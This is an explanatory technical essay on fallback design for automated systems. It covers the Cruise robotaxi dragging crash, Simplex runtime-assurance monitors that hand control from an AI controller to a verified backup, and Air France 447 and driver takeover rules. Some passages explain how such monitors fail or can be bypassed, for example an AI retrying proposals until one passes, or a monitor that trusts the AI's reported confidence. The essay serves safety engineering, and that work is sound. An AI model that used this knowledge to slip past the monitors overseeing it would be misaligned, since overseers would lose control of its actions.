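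The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what followed, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The taxi started to brake 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Exponent thought a human driver would probably not have avoided her either. It also found that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she landed, a finding Koopman (2024) stresses in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

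The front left wheel ran over her, and 1.78 seconds after the impact the taxi stopped with her underneath. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software's next action depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car would stay where it was, and in many others it would pull over out of traffic.

The impact was at the front, but the software classified it as a side collision. It therefore selected a pullover to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the location as a stopping place. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi moved off again. It reached 7.7 miles an hour and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

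At 3.8 seconds her body was resisting the car enough to trigger its traction control. At 5.8 seconds the software detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, put the car into a degraded state and commanded a stop. The car came to rest at 8.8 seconds with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's fallback was event-based, and it failed the way a reactor crew does when it picks the wrong accident from a list. The designers had removed part of the risk by treating everything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it did not matter that the software could not consistently classify the woman. But the software also had to locate her, and at such close range the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors. Once the software had identified the wrong event, nothing in the procedure made it check again before moving.

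A state-based rule would have depended on whether a person might be touching the car or underneath it. The software had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away and lost her, and the car had then hit something. That was enough reason to stay still, whether the impact was at the front or the side. Koopman proposes such a rule, under which a car should locate every pedestrian, including anyone who may be underneath it, before moving after a collision. Exponent likewise wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Such a driver would not have needed to know what the car had hit.

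The response that ended the dragging was state-based. The software never recognised that someone was under the car, but it did detect that the wheels were not turning together, and this triggered a stop. Without that response, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. It still took three seconds to stop, although firm braking at half the acceleration of gravity would have stopped it in 0.7 seconds from its top speed during the dragging. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman thinks the timing fits a mode in which the car slows gradually. That mode makes sense when a car's computer is failing in traffic, but not when a person is under the car.

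Cruise commissioned and partly redacted Exponent's analysis, and Koopman worked from the published version, but the two accounts agree on the sequence of events. In its own recall report, Cruise also blamed the wrong classification.

### Whether the car should have stayed still

Staying still would have been better in this crash. Cruise changed its software so that a car in the same situation would stay still, and recalled the old version from all 950 vehicles. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would average one to ten such collisions a year.

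But a rule to stay still after every collision would cause other accidents. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Cruise in December 2022. Its summary of the inquiry, *Investigation*, notes that immobilised vehicles can also increase the risk of a crash. A stopped car may be on a railway crossing, on fire or blocking an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise's taxis obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Koopman speculates that this criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly.

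Whether the vehicle should wait or move depends on how likely it is that someone is trapped and how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose a taxi in a city street has hit something it cannot identify. To use invented numbers, if there is a 1 in 100 chance that a person is underneath and a 1 in 10,000 chance that waiting 30 seconds in the lane will cause a serious crash, moving at once is a hundred times more likely to hurt someone than waiting. On an unlit motorway, the object is more likely to be debris. If the chance of a trapped person there is 1 in 2,000 and the chance of a serious crash while waiting is 1 in 200, waiting is ten times more dangerous than moving.

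A sensible default after a possible collision with a person is therefore to stop and stay put until someone has checked. The car should move sooner only if it detects a specific danger in staying, such as a fire or an approaching train. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds, while it was still dragging the woman. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. The emergency services later asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. Even a small movement could have injured her further, and only the people beside the car could judge that risk.

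This default passes the second test only if someone responds. A car may wait a long time for remote staff when many others need help at once, as Waymo's taxis did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

### Specifying each degraded mode

Cruise had a separate list of degraded states for faults in the car itself. Cruise ranked them by how much driving ability the car had left:

| State | What the car can still do | What it does |
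|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything, despite a harmless fault | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Drive, if necessary under stricter limits | Finishes its trip, returns to the depot and takes no new ones |
| 3 | Reach the side of the road | Pulls over, parks and turns on its hazard lights |
| 4 | Drive on its secondary system only | Slows gradually, steers away from places such as junctions, and parks |
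| 5 | Stop in its lane | Stops quickly and parks |

This list is state-based because it classifies the car by the abilities it has left, so a broken sensor and a crashed computer can put it in the same state. But the list covers only the car's own condition, and a car that is working properly can still have a person underneath it. Exponent found that the taxi was not in a degraded state just before the crash and that no hardware or software fault contributed. The designers needed a second set of states for the car's surroundings, and a rule that a state in either set could stop the car from moving.

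The list also omits details that engineers and operators need. It gives no speed for the stricter limits in state 2. The published descriptions do not specify which signals put the car into each state, how long it may take to reach the roadside in state 3, or what remote staff see on their screens. For every degraded mode, designers should write down which functions remain, what limits apply, how long the mode may last, what triggers it and what the operator is told.

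A made-up example shows how these entries depend on one another. A warehouse robot is carrying a stack of boxes at 2 metres a second when its long-range sensor fails. Its remaining sensor can see only 2 metres ahead. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, must brake gently at 1 metre per second squared to keep the boxes from toppling, and should stop half a metre short of any obstacle. At a speed of *v* metres a second it needs 0.3*v* + *v*²/2 metres to stop, and it has 1.5 metres available. The highest speed at which it can stop in that distance is about 1.46 metres a second, so the designers set the limit at 1.4.

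| Item | Entry for this mode |
|---|---|
| Functions that remain | Driving forward, steering, braking and lowering the load |
| Limits | 1.4 metres a second, marked routes only, no new loads |
| Time allowed | Ten minutes to reach an unloading bay, after which the robot lowers the load where it is and stops |
| Entry signal | No valid long-range reading for 0.2 seconds, whatever the reason |
| What the operator is told | The long-range sensor has failed, the robot is going to bay 4 at reduced speed and should arrive in six minutes, and nobody needs to act unless it stops |
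| Return to normal | A person inspects the sensor and authorises a restart |

The designers also have to check the change from one mode to the other. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect the failure and another 0.6 seconds to slow down. During that time it is going too fast for its remaining sensor and has to rely on its last long-range reading, which will be up to 0.8 seconds old. If people can step into its path that quickly, it has to drive more slowly in normal operation too.

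*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends much the same approach for robots run by learned models. A degraded mode is more than normal operation with worse performance, so it needs explicit limits on what the robot may do. For each condition the robot monitors, designers should specify the signal, how often the robot checks it, the threshold, the response, the deadline for that response and who must confirm or resolve the problem. The survey also argues that a robot should not continue a high-risk task unchanged merely because it has not yet identified the fault.

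The survey proposes that each lost connection should disable only the abilities that depend on it. A robot that relies on a remote computer to plan its tasks might stop accepting new ones when the network fails, but its balance and brakes should run on board. Before starting a task, it should also check that it has enough battery to recover safely from a failure partway through. The warehouse robot would need enough charge to reach the bay at the slower speed and lower the boxes, as well as enough to finish the delivery.

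Teams of people and robots also need to divide responsibility for handling failures. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers for *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026). They conclude that a specification for degradation should state who stabilises the system, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what happens next. In their analysis, the robot usually detects the failure and enters its safe mode, a person typically chooses the response, and both carry it out. The person needs to know the type and severity of the failure to make this choice, so a general error light is not enough.

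One requirement they quote, from a NASA standard, is that a robot should report its expected state as well as its present one, for example whether its battery will last for the remaining distance. The warehouse robot's message does this by giving its arrival time. Ten of the 361 requirements concern telling people when the mode changes, and only three concern telling them when a decision aid has reached its limits. These counts reflect what the writers of standards have thought about, and five experts judged the resulting categories useful. Neither this work nor the survey measured whether robots built to such requirements have fewer accidents.

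Both also deal with leaving a degraded mode. One requirement that Mavridou and colleagues quote allows a robot to resume after a failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside its shared workspace, where they can't be in its way. Under the survey's approach, the robot could resume only once the problem had been resolved and it had fresh authorisation, and there would be a limit on how often it could try to recover by itself. Without such a limit, a robot with a loose sensor cable might restart whenever the sensor reconnected, and cross the warehouse at full speed between failures.

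## Setting the switch from an AI controller to a simpler backup

The warehouse robot slows down because a sensor has stopped sending readings, a failure that is easy to detect. A robot run by a learned controller can also be in danger even when all its parts work, because the controller issues a bad command. Engineers usually cannot prove in advance that this will never happen, but they can add a simpler controller and a switch that selects, many times a second, which of the two acts.

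The Simplex architecture has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. It is the classic form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a verified backup before the system crosses a safety limit.

The computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. An engineer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she cannot verify. She runs the fast one, but lets it only rearrange the items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

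A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. According to Sha, a command of unknown quality is still safe to carry out if the backup could recover from the state it leads to. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight control software is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

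The monitor therefore works without an explanation of why the main controller acts as it does, even when that controller is a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responded to the aircraft's path towards the ground, so it did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

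### The recoverable set

A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish between the states that a safety rule allows and the smaller set from which the system can stay safe.

Let *A* be the set of allowed states. Let *b*(*t*, *x*) be the state the system reaches if it starts in state *x* and the backup controls it for *t* seconds. The recoverable set is then

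*R* = { *x* : *b*(*t*, *x*) is in *A* for every *t* ≥ 0 }

In words, a state is recoverable if the backup could take over there and never break the safety rule.

At each check, the monitor predicts the state *x′* that the system will be in at the next check if it carries out the AI's command. The switching rule, in the form given in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), is

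command applied = the AI's command, if *x′* is in *R*; the backup's command otherwise

If the system starts in *R*, it stays there, because every accepted AI command leads to another state in *R* and the backup keeps the system in *R* once it has control. The monitor has to predict the state one step ahead because a single bad command could take the system out of *R* before the next check, and it would then be too late to switch.

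Engineers cannot simulate the backup forever, so they simulate it until it reaches a state they already know it can hold, such as a stopped car or an aircraft flying in a circle. Auto GCAS does this in flight by comparing its predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. Other designers compute in advance the set of states from which the backup can recover, then check during operation whether the present state is in that set. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find the set with mathematical functions that mark a boundary the system cannot cross. Checking a state is fast, but for a complicated machine engineers can often find only part of the true set, so the monitor switches earlier than it has to. Simulating during operation copes better with changing surroundings but needs more computing power, and small errors grow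 as the prediction gets longer.

### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can only brake in a straight line. As with the warehouse robot, the car needs *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, where *v* is its speed, *a* is its deceleration and *τ* is the total delay before the brakes act. The delay includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the computing time and the brakes' response time.

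With braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 6 metres before the brakes act and 33.3 metres while braking. The monitor must switch by the time the obstacle is 39.3 metres away. On a wet road that allows only 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance doubles and the monitor must switch by 72.7 metres.

| Assumption | Latest switching distance |
|---|---|
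| Braking at 6 m/s² | 39.3 m |
| Same, but the AI accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 42.5 m |
| Same as the first row, but the true speed may be 0.5 m/s higher and the true distance 2 m shorter than measured | 43.2 m |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 72.7 m |

If the monitor uses the dry-road figure on the wet road, it switches 33.3 metres too late. The backup then brakes as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 14 metres a second (51 kilometres an hour). Using the wet-road figure everywhere would prevent this, but on dry roads the backup would brake for many obstacles that the AI was about to steer around.

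### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch is abrupt. The car drives normally until it is 39.3 metres from the obstacle and then brakes as hard as it can. Engineers can intervene more gradually with a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. At each step, a filter picks the command closest to the AI's that satisfies

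rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. For the car, ignoring the delay, *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, *v*²/12. If *γ* is 1 per second and the car is doing 20 metres a second, the filter lets the AI accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 60 metres away. At 50 metres the car has to brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, and at 33.3 metres it has to brake at its maximum of 6 metres per second squared.

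Hobbs and colleagues say such filters correct smoothly and avoid the rapid back-and-forth of a switch. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, argue instead that small fluctuations near the edge can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators. Both may be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory can still jitter when its measurements are noisy. Jäger and colleagues also point out that a suitable *h* is hard to find for a machine with limited actuators. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may have no solution or take too long.

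Shielding is a similar method for controllers that choose from a list of separate actions, such as one that moves a robot between squares on a grid. The shield removes every action that could lead to a state with no safe way out, and the AI picks from the rest. Researchers also use shields during trial-and-error learning, to keep the AI from damaging the machine. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest using both a shield to block individual bad actions and a switch to take control away from the AI altogether when the assumptions behind its use no longer hold.

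### The cost of switching too early

Switching early protects against the immediate danger, but it interrupts the work and can lead people to disable the protection. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The developers therefore ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground.

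The right balance depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Lift doors that reopen for no reason only slightly annoy people, so Hobbs and colleagues would accept many more false alarms there than in a fighter aircraft.

Designers can also delay the switch safely by finding more of the true recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues tried this with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Whether a backup can bring the robot back in time depends on how sharply the path curves, so a single set valid for every curve has to be small. They instead computed a separate set in advance for each range of curvature. As the robot drives, the monitor requires its state to be in all the sets for the curves ahead, and ignores the rest. They also gave the robot two backups, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovers sooner. The AI keeps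 control as long as either could take over.

They ran 1,000 simulations for each of four setups and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in every run. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from its path. With both backups available, the monitor switched when the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single backups, a small gain that comes from having two backups. The driving tests did not include a robot with one fixed set for all curves, so they do not show how much the curve-by-curve sets helped.

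Better information can also prevent unnecessary switches. In Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, a verified detector uses laser measurements to find obstacles the AI has missed. The detector cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may also stop for one in the next lane. A later design, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), lets the backup use the AI's lane detection, so the car only releases the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane.

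They tested this in simulation by replaying commands the AI had given on an empty road, to mimic it missing an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the AI alone and stopped in time in all ten with either backup. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one run out of ten with the older backup and in seven with the new one, again without a collision. In a separate simulator, the backup also sent the obstacle's position to the AI's route planner so that the car could steer around it, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

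Safety standards normally forbid a backup to use unverified AI outputs, because one fault could then disable both the AI and the backup. Bansal and colleagues mapped the dependencies between functions to find when an exception is acceptable. In their proof, the backup may use an AI output only if it neither feeds into the AI's obstacle detection nor depends on it. For example, the backup may not use images that the AI has already processed for obstacle detection, because an error in them could hide an obstacle from both systems. Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work, the lane detection is correct and obstacles do not move.

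### Checking the whole task

The monitor enforces only the requirements its designers put into the set *A*. If *A* covers only collisions, the monitor won't step in when the AI drives safely but misses the places it was supposed to visit. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) defined the allowed states so that the car also had to pass its checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish before its fuel ran out. For each type of monitor, they then ran 108 simulated drives in which they gave the car faulty commands that broke these rules.

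An ordinary Simplex monitor, which was built to prevent collisions, detected none of the faults, and the car completed 44 percent of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that checked the mission rules only at the present moment detected 41 percent of the faults, but the success rate stayed at 44 percent because it often detected them too late for the car to finish the mission. The new monitor predicted whether the mission would still be possible several steps later, and the success rate rose to 73 percent.

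Predicting further ahead also reduced interventions. The backup intervened about 17 times per drive when the monitor predicted one step ahead and about five times when it predicted four, while the share of successful missions rose from 52 to 72 percent. In drives without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8 percent of acceptable commands.

### Handing control back to the AI

If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the system is back in the recoverable set, the AI and the backup can repeatedly undo each other's actions. Suppose an AI keeps steering a robot off its path. The backup turns the robot back, the monitor detects that it is recoverable and restores the AI, and the AI steers it off again. This may happen several times a second.

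The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a neural network to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. They calculated an index from the angles and speeds. It is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the states from which they expect the backup to recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. When they pushed the pendulum too hard for the network to recover, the backup steadied it and the network then resumed control.

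The best gap between the two limits depends on the system. Jäger and colleagues tried several return limits with their robot and found no systematic difference, because the robot's recoverable set extended well beyond the region where the AI regained control. To keep their two backups from alternating, they allowed a switch only to the one that recovers faster, which limits the number of switches in each recovery.

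Some systems keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft will clear the ground, and other systems wait for a person to reset them. Waiting for a person makes sense when the AI may be faulty, because it may make the same mistake again after the backup has restored a good state. Hysteresis would only slow the switching back and forth, so automatic restarts of the AI need a limit, as they do for the warehouse robot.

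### When the guarantee does not depend on the AI

Simplex is attractive partly because a company should be able to retrain its AI every week without proving the whole system safe again. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) derived the mathematical conditions for this and found that a common way of checking commands does not meet them.

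Suppose a monitor tests each proposed command and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Letting the AI try again after a rejection makes it more likely that a dangerous command will be accepted. If every proposal is dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. With 50 proposals, the chance is 92 percent. This can happen without any attempt to evade the monitor, because many AI planners routinely generate several options and use the first that passes. Retrying would add no risk if the monitor judged every proposal the same way, but designers usually cannot count on that.

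Wan and colleagues would have the monitor work out the whole set of permitted commands before it considers what the AI wants. The designers then have to limit the chance that this set contains any dangerous command at all. If they do, it does not matter how many commands the AI tries or how it chooses among them. Two other conditions complete the guarantee:

- The AI has no way around the monitor. If a command is outside the permitted set, the backup takes over.
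- The designers have shown that the backup can keep the system safe from any state that permitted commands can lead to.

For example, suppose the monitor's estimate of the state has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at any point during a trip, and the proof about the backup has at most the same chance of failing. If the monitor computes the permitted set by a fixed rule, the chance of an accident is at most 2 in 10,000. This limit holds whichever AI is driving, even if the company replaces the AI halfway through the trip. A worse AI would only make the backup take over more often.

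This standard rules out a monitor that skips its checks when the AI reports high confidence, because the AI could then bypass them. Synergistic Simplex also fails the standard, because an incorrect lane estimate can make the backup ignore an obstacle that the older version would have stopped for. Developers would have to recheck the lane detector whenever they retrained it. An AI output is harmless if it can only remove commands from the permitted set.

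### Where the switch fails

The monitor relies on an estimate of the system's state, which may be wrong. Designers can allow for small errors by switching earlier, as in the third row of the braking table, but a larger error can make the method fail. Zheng and colleagues give the example of software that fails to detect a pedestrian. The monitor may then calculate correctly and still let the car drive on.

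Sometimes the sensors cannot distinguish two states that need different actions. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for this case:

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the chance of permitting an action when it is dangerous, *β* is the chance of refusing it when it is safe, and *δ* measures how well the sensors can tell the two states apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a car is 50 metres from an obstacle, for example, driving on for a moment may be safe on a dry road but not on a wet one. If the sensors cannot tell wet from dry and the designers accept a 1 percent chance of driving on in the wet, the monitor can permit it on a dry road at most 1 percent of the time. If *δ* is 0.3, the maximum rises to 31 percent. Better software cannot raise this limit. The designers need a better sensor, an action that is safe on both surfaces, or proof that the car will never meet one of the two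 surfaces. Reactor procedure writers faced much the same choice when different accidents produced the same readings.

A sensor fault is especially dangerous when both controllers use the sensor. Nesti and colleagues also tested their design on a small rover. They ran the neural network and the backup in separate partitions of one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack in the network's partition could not corrupt the backup. But both controllers used distances from the same laser sensor, so a false reading could cause errors in both. In the Lufthansa A321, the frozen sensors gave the flight computers false readings that matched, so comparing them did not reveal the fault.

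Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when a system it relies on has failed, for the same reason that Airbus computers turn off some protections. If it started one with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Sharing an AI output creates the same weakness. In Synergistic Simplex, lane detection and obstacle detection use the same camera and laser data, so glare or dirt could affect both. Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when both fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lane error alone leads to an unsafe command 20 percent of the time, an uncorrected obstacle error does so 90 percent of the time, and the lane error misleads the new backup half the time. The total risk is then 20 percent with the older backup, 56 percent with the new one and 92 percent with no backup. They exclude this case from their guarantee, arguing that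 a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway. The exclusion is reasonable if both rarely fail together, but their tests did not measure how often that happens.

The model of the machine can also be wrong, like the braking value on the wet road. Jäger and colleagues first ran simulations using the same equations as their proof, and predicting one step of 0.05 seconds kept the robot within its 1-metre limit. With the same prediction, a real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. The proof had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. With a prediction of half a second, the robot with two backups still broke the limit three times in 43 interventions. With three-quarters of a second, it stayed within 0.69 metres.

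They then let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track three times, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, and it stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. This is encouraging, but they had chosen the prediction time by experiment. The proof no longer covers the real robot, and a different surface or a heavier load might require a longer prediction time.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical damage can also change how a machine moves, making the model of it inaccurate, so a backup designed for the intact machine may no longer work. Their RSimplex design has a more tolerant backup and a monitor that tracks how uncertain the model has become.

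Finally, the backup may be unable to reach a safe state. Tsai and Hariri examined the 30 drives that failed despite their mission monitor. The backup took over in all 30 but could not rescue the mission, often because of dense traffic. The monitor detected the problem late or not at all in only nine of these drives. In most of the others, a backup that could do more than slow down and stay in its lane would probably have helped more than a more sensitive monitor.

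The guarantee also requires the system to start inside the recoverable set, and an outside event can take it out of that set even if the AI makes no mistake. If a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time even on a dry road. Braking would still reduce the impact speed from 20 metres a second to about 10.6. To avoid the collision, the monitor would have to assume that someone might step out from anywhere the car cannot see. Where the car can see only 30 metres ahead, that assumption would limit it to about 17 metres a second.

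## Handing control to a pilot, driver or remote operator

A backup controller can take over within a fraction of a second because it is already running and has current sensor readings. A person usually has to stop doing something else first. A takeover, the transfer of active control from automation to a person, has five steps, and each needs different information:

| Step | What the person needs | Is the cause needed? |
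|---|---|---|
| Notice | An unmistakable signal that control is passing to them | No |
| Orient | The present state of the system, what still works and who is in control | No, but the readings must be trustworthy |
| Decide | The available responses and the time left | Only if different causes call for different actions |
| Act | Controls that respond in a way the person expects | No |
| Stabilise | Feedback on whether the action is working | No |

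The person can look for the cause once the system is stable. The steps often overlap, and people sometimes act before they have oriented themselves, which can make the problem worse.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. According to the official French investigation, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so the computers can calculate airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, which removed the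 stall protection.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot on the right took control. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved his stick to the left and back. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot said they had lost the speeds. |
| About 30 seconds | The left-hand airspeed display was correct again. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying set full thrust and raised the nose. |
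| About 1 minute | All three airspeed displays agreed, at 185 knots. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain came back. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The pilot flying lowered the nose, and the stall warning, which had stopped, started again. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea. Everyone on board died. |

The pilot flying noticed the disconnection and had his hand on the stick almost at once, but he never stabilised the aircraft. He moved the stick almost fully from side to side, and within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. *Sustained Stall*, Lacagnina's article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes the nose-up movement as inadvertent. The pilot was startled, and turbulence made the stick harder to use while he levelled the wings. In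 alternate law the aircraft also responded differently from usual to sideways stick movements.

The crew could have kept the aircraft flying safely without an airspeed reading. At a given weight and height, pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon) and thrust determine the speed, and neither reading depended on the blocked probes. Shortly before the failure, the aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, so holding that pitch and leaving the thrust alone would have kept the speed much the same.

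Airbus had a procedure based on this principle. If the loss of airspeed data put the flight at risk, the pilots were to set pitch and thrust from memory, which at that height meant 5 degrees nose-up and climb thrust. They would then level off and look up more exact values in a table. The procedure works whether ice, an insect nest or a computer fault has made the readings wrong. On this flight, the pilots would have needed it for only about a minute, until the three displays matched again.

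All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator, the pilot flying on 2 February, four months before the accident. Yet BEA lists the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the relevant procedure as one of the causes. The other copilot had correctly named the problem within 11 seconds. He then read out messages from the warning display in no clear order, including the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. Both resulted from the loss of airspeed readings, and neither message gave the pitch the pilots needed to hold.

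Unlike reactor crews, whose first procedure after a trip directs them to the next one, the copilots had to remember which procedure applied while one of them struggled to control the aircraft. Designers can make this easier by putting the first action in the handover message. For example, a display could show that the airspeed is unreliable, along with the last steady pitch and thrust for the pilots to hold.

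The right response also changed during the accident. About 44 seconds after the disconnection, the nose was down to about 6 degrees and the pilot had the roll under control. Two seconds later the stall warning sounded, and he raised the nose again. Once the wing had stalled, the crew needed to lower the nose and keep it down until the angle of attack decreased. Pilots can do this without knowing what caused the stall, but they have to recognise that the aircraft has stalled, and BEA found that this crew never did.

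The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid, even though the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. A pilot who trusted the warning could easily conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall. Nobody knows whether this pilot did, but the A330 did not display the angle of attack, which would have contradicted that conclusion. The crew had a similar difficulty to the reactor crews who could not tell whether a relief valve was still leaking.

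The crew also had trouble sharing control. After a minute and a half, the copilot on the left took over, but the one on the right took control back almost immediately without saying so. Later they both moved their sticks at the same time. The aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned, and neither copilot could tell him what state it was in.

### Ten seconds for a driver to respond

An aircraft at 35,000 feet has minutes before it reaches the ground, while a car on a motorway may have only seconds to avoid a hazard. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep to their lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input. They may do this only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic.

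When the car needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, a request to take over. If it knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it has to do so as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies to a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation. The car then follows a fixed sequence:

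1. It keeps driving, and turns off films and other distractions on its built-in screens.
2. Within 4 seconds it makes the demand more insistent.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the start of the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
4. Once stopped, it stays there until the driver moves it. The driver cannot turn the system on again without restarting the car.

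After a severe failure, the car may begin the third step immediately.

The car normally has to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a demand to take over, though this minimum is not an estimate of how long a driver needs. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in that time and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit. If the driver does not respond, the car therefore stops about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the demand, or in somewhat less distance if it slows down while it waits.

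The sequence is much the same for a failed camera as for missing lane markings, so the driver can take the wheel before knowing what has gone wrong. The most urgent actions stay automated. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself, even during a transition demand. The designers of the EPR reactor automated urgent actions for the same reason.

The car has to check continuously that the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over. It also monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. If fewer than two of these have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. These checks can establish that a driver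 is awake and in position, but not that he is aware of a hazard such as a lorry about to pull out.

### Touching the wheel and controlling the car

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by takeover time. The international standard ISO 21959 defines it as the time from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, notes that some studies measure until the driver shows readiness, for example by putting their hands back on the wheel, while others measure until the driver first steers, brakes or accelerates deliberately. The review uses the second definition, which still marks only the start of manual control.

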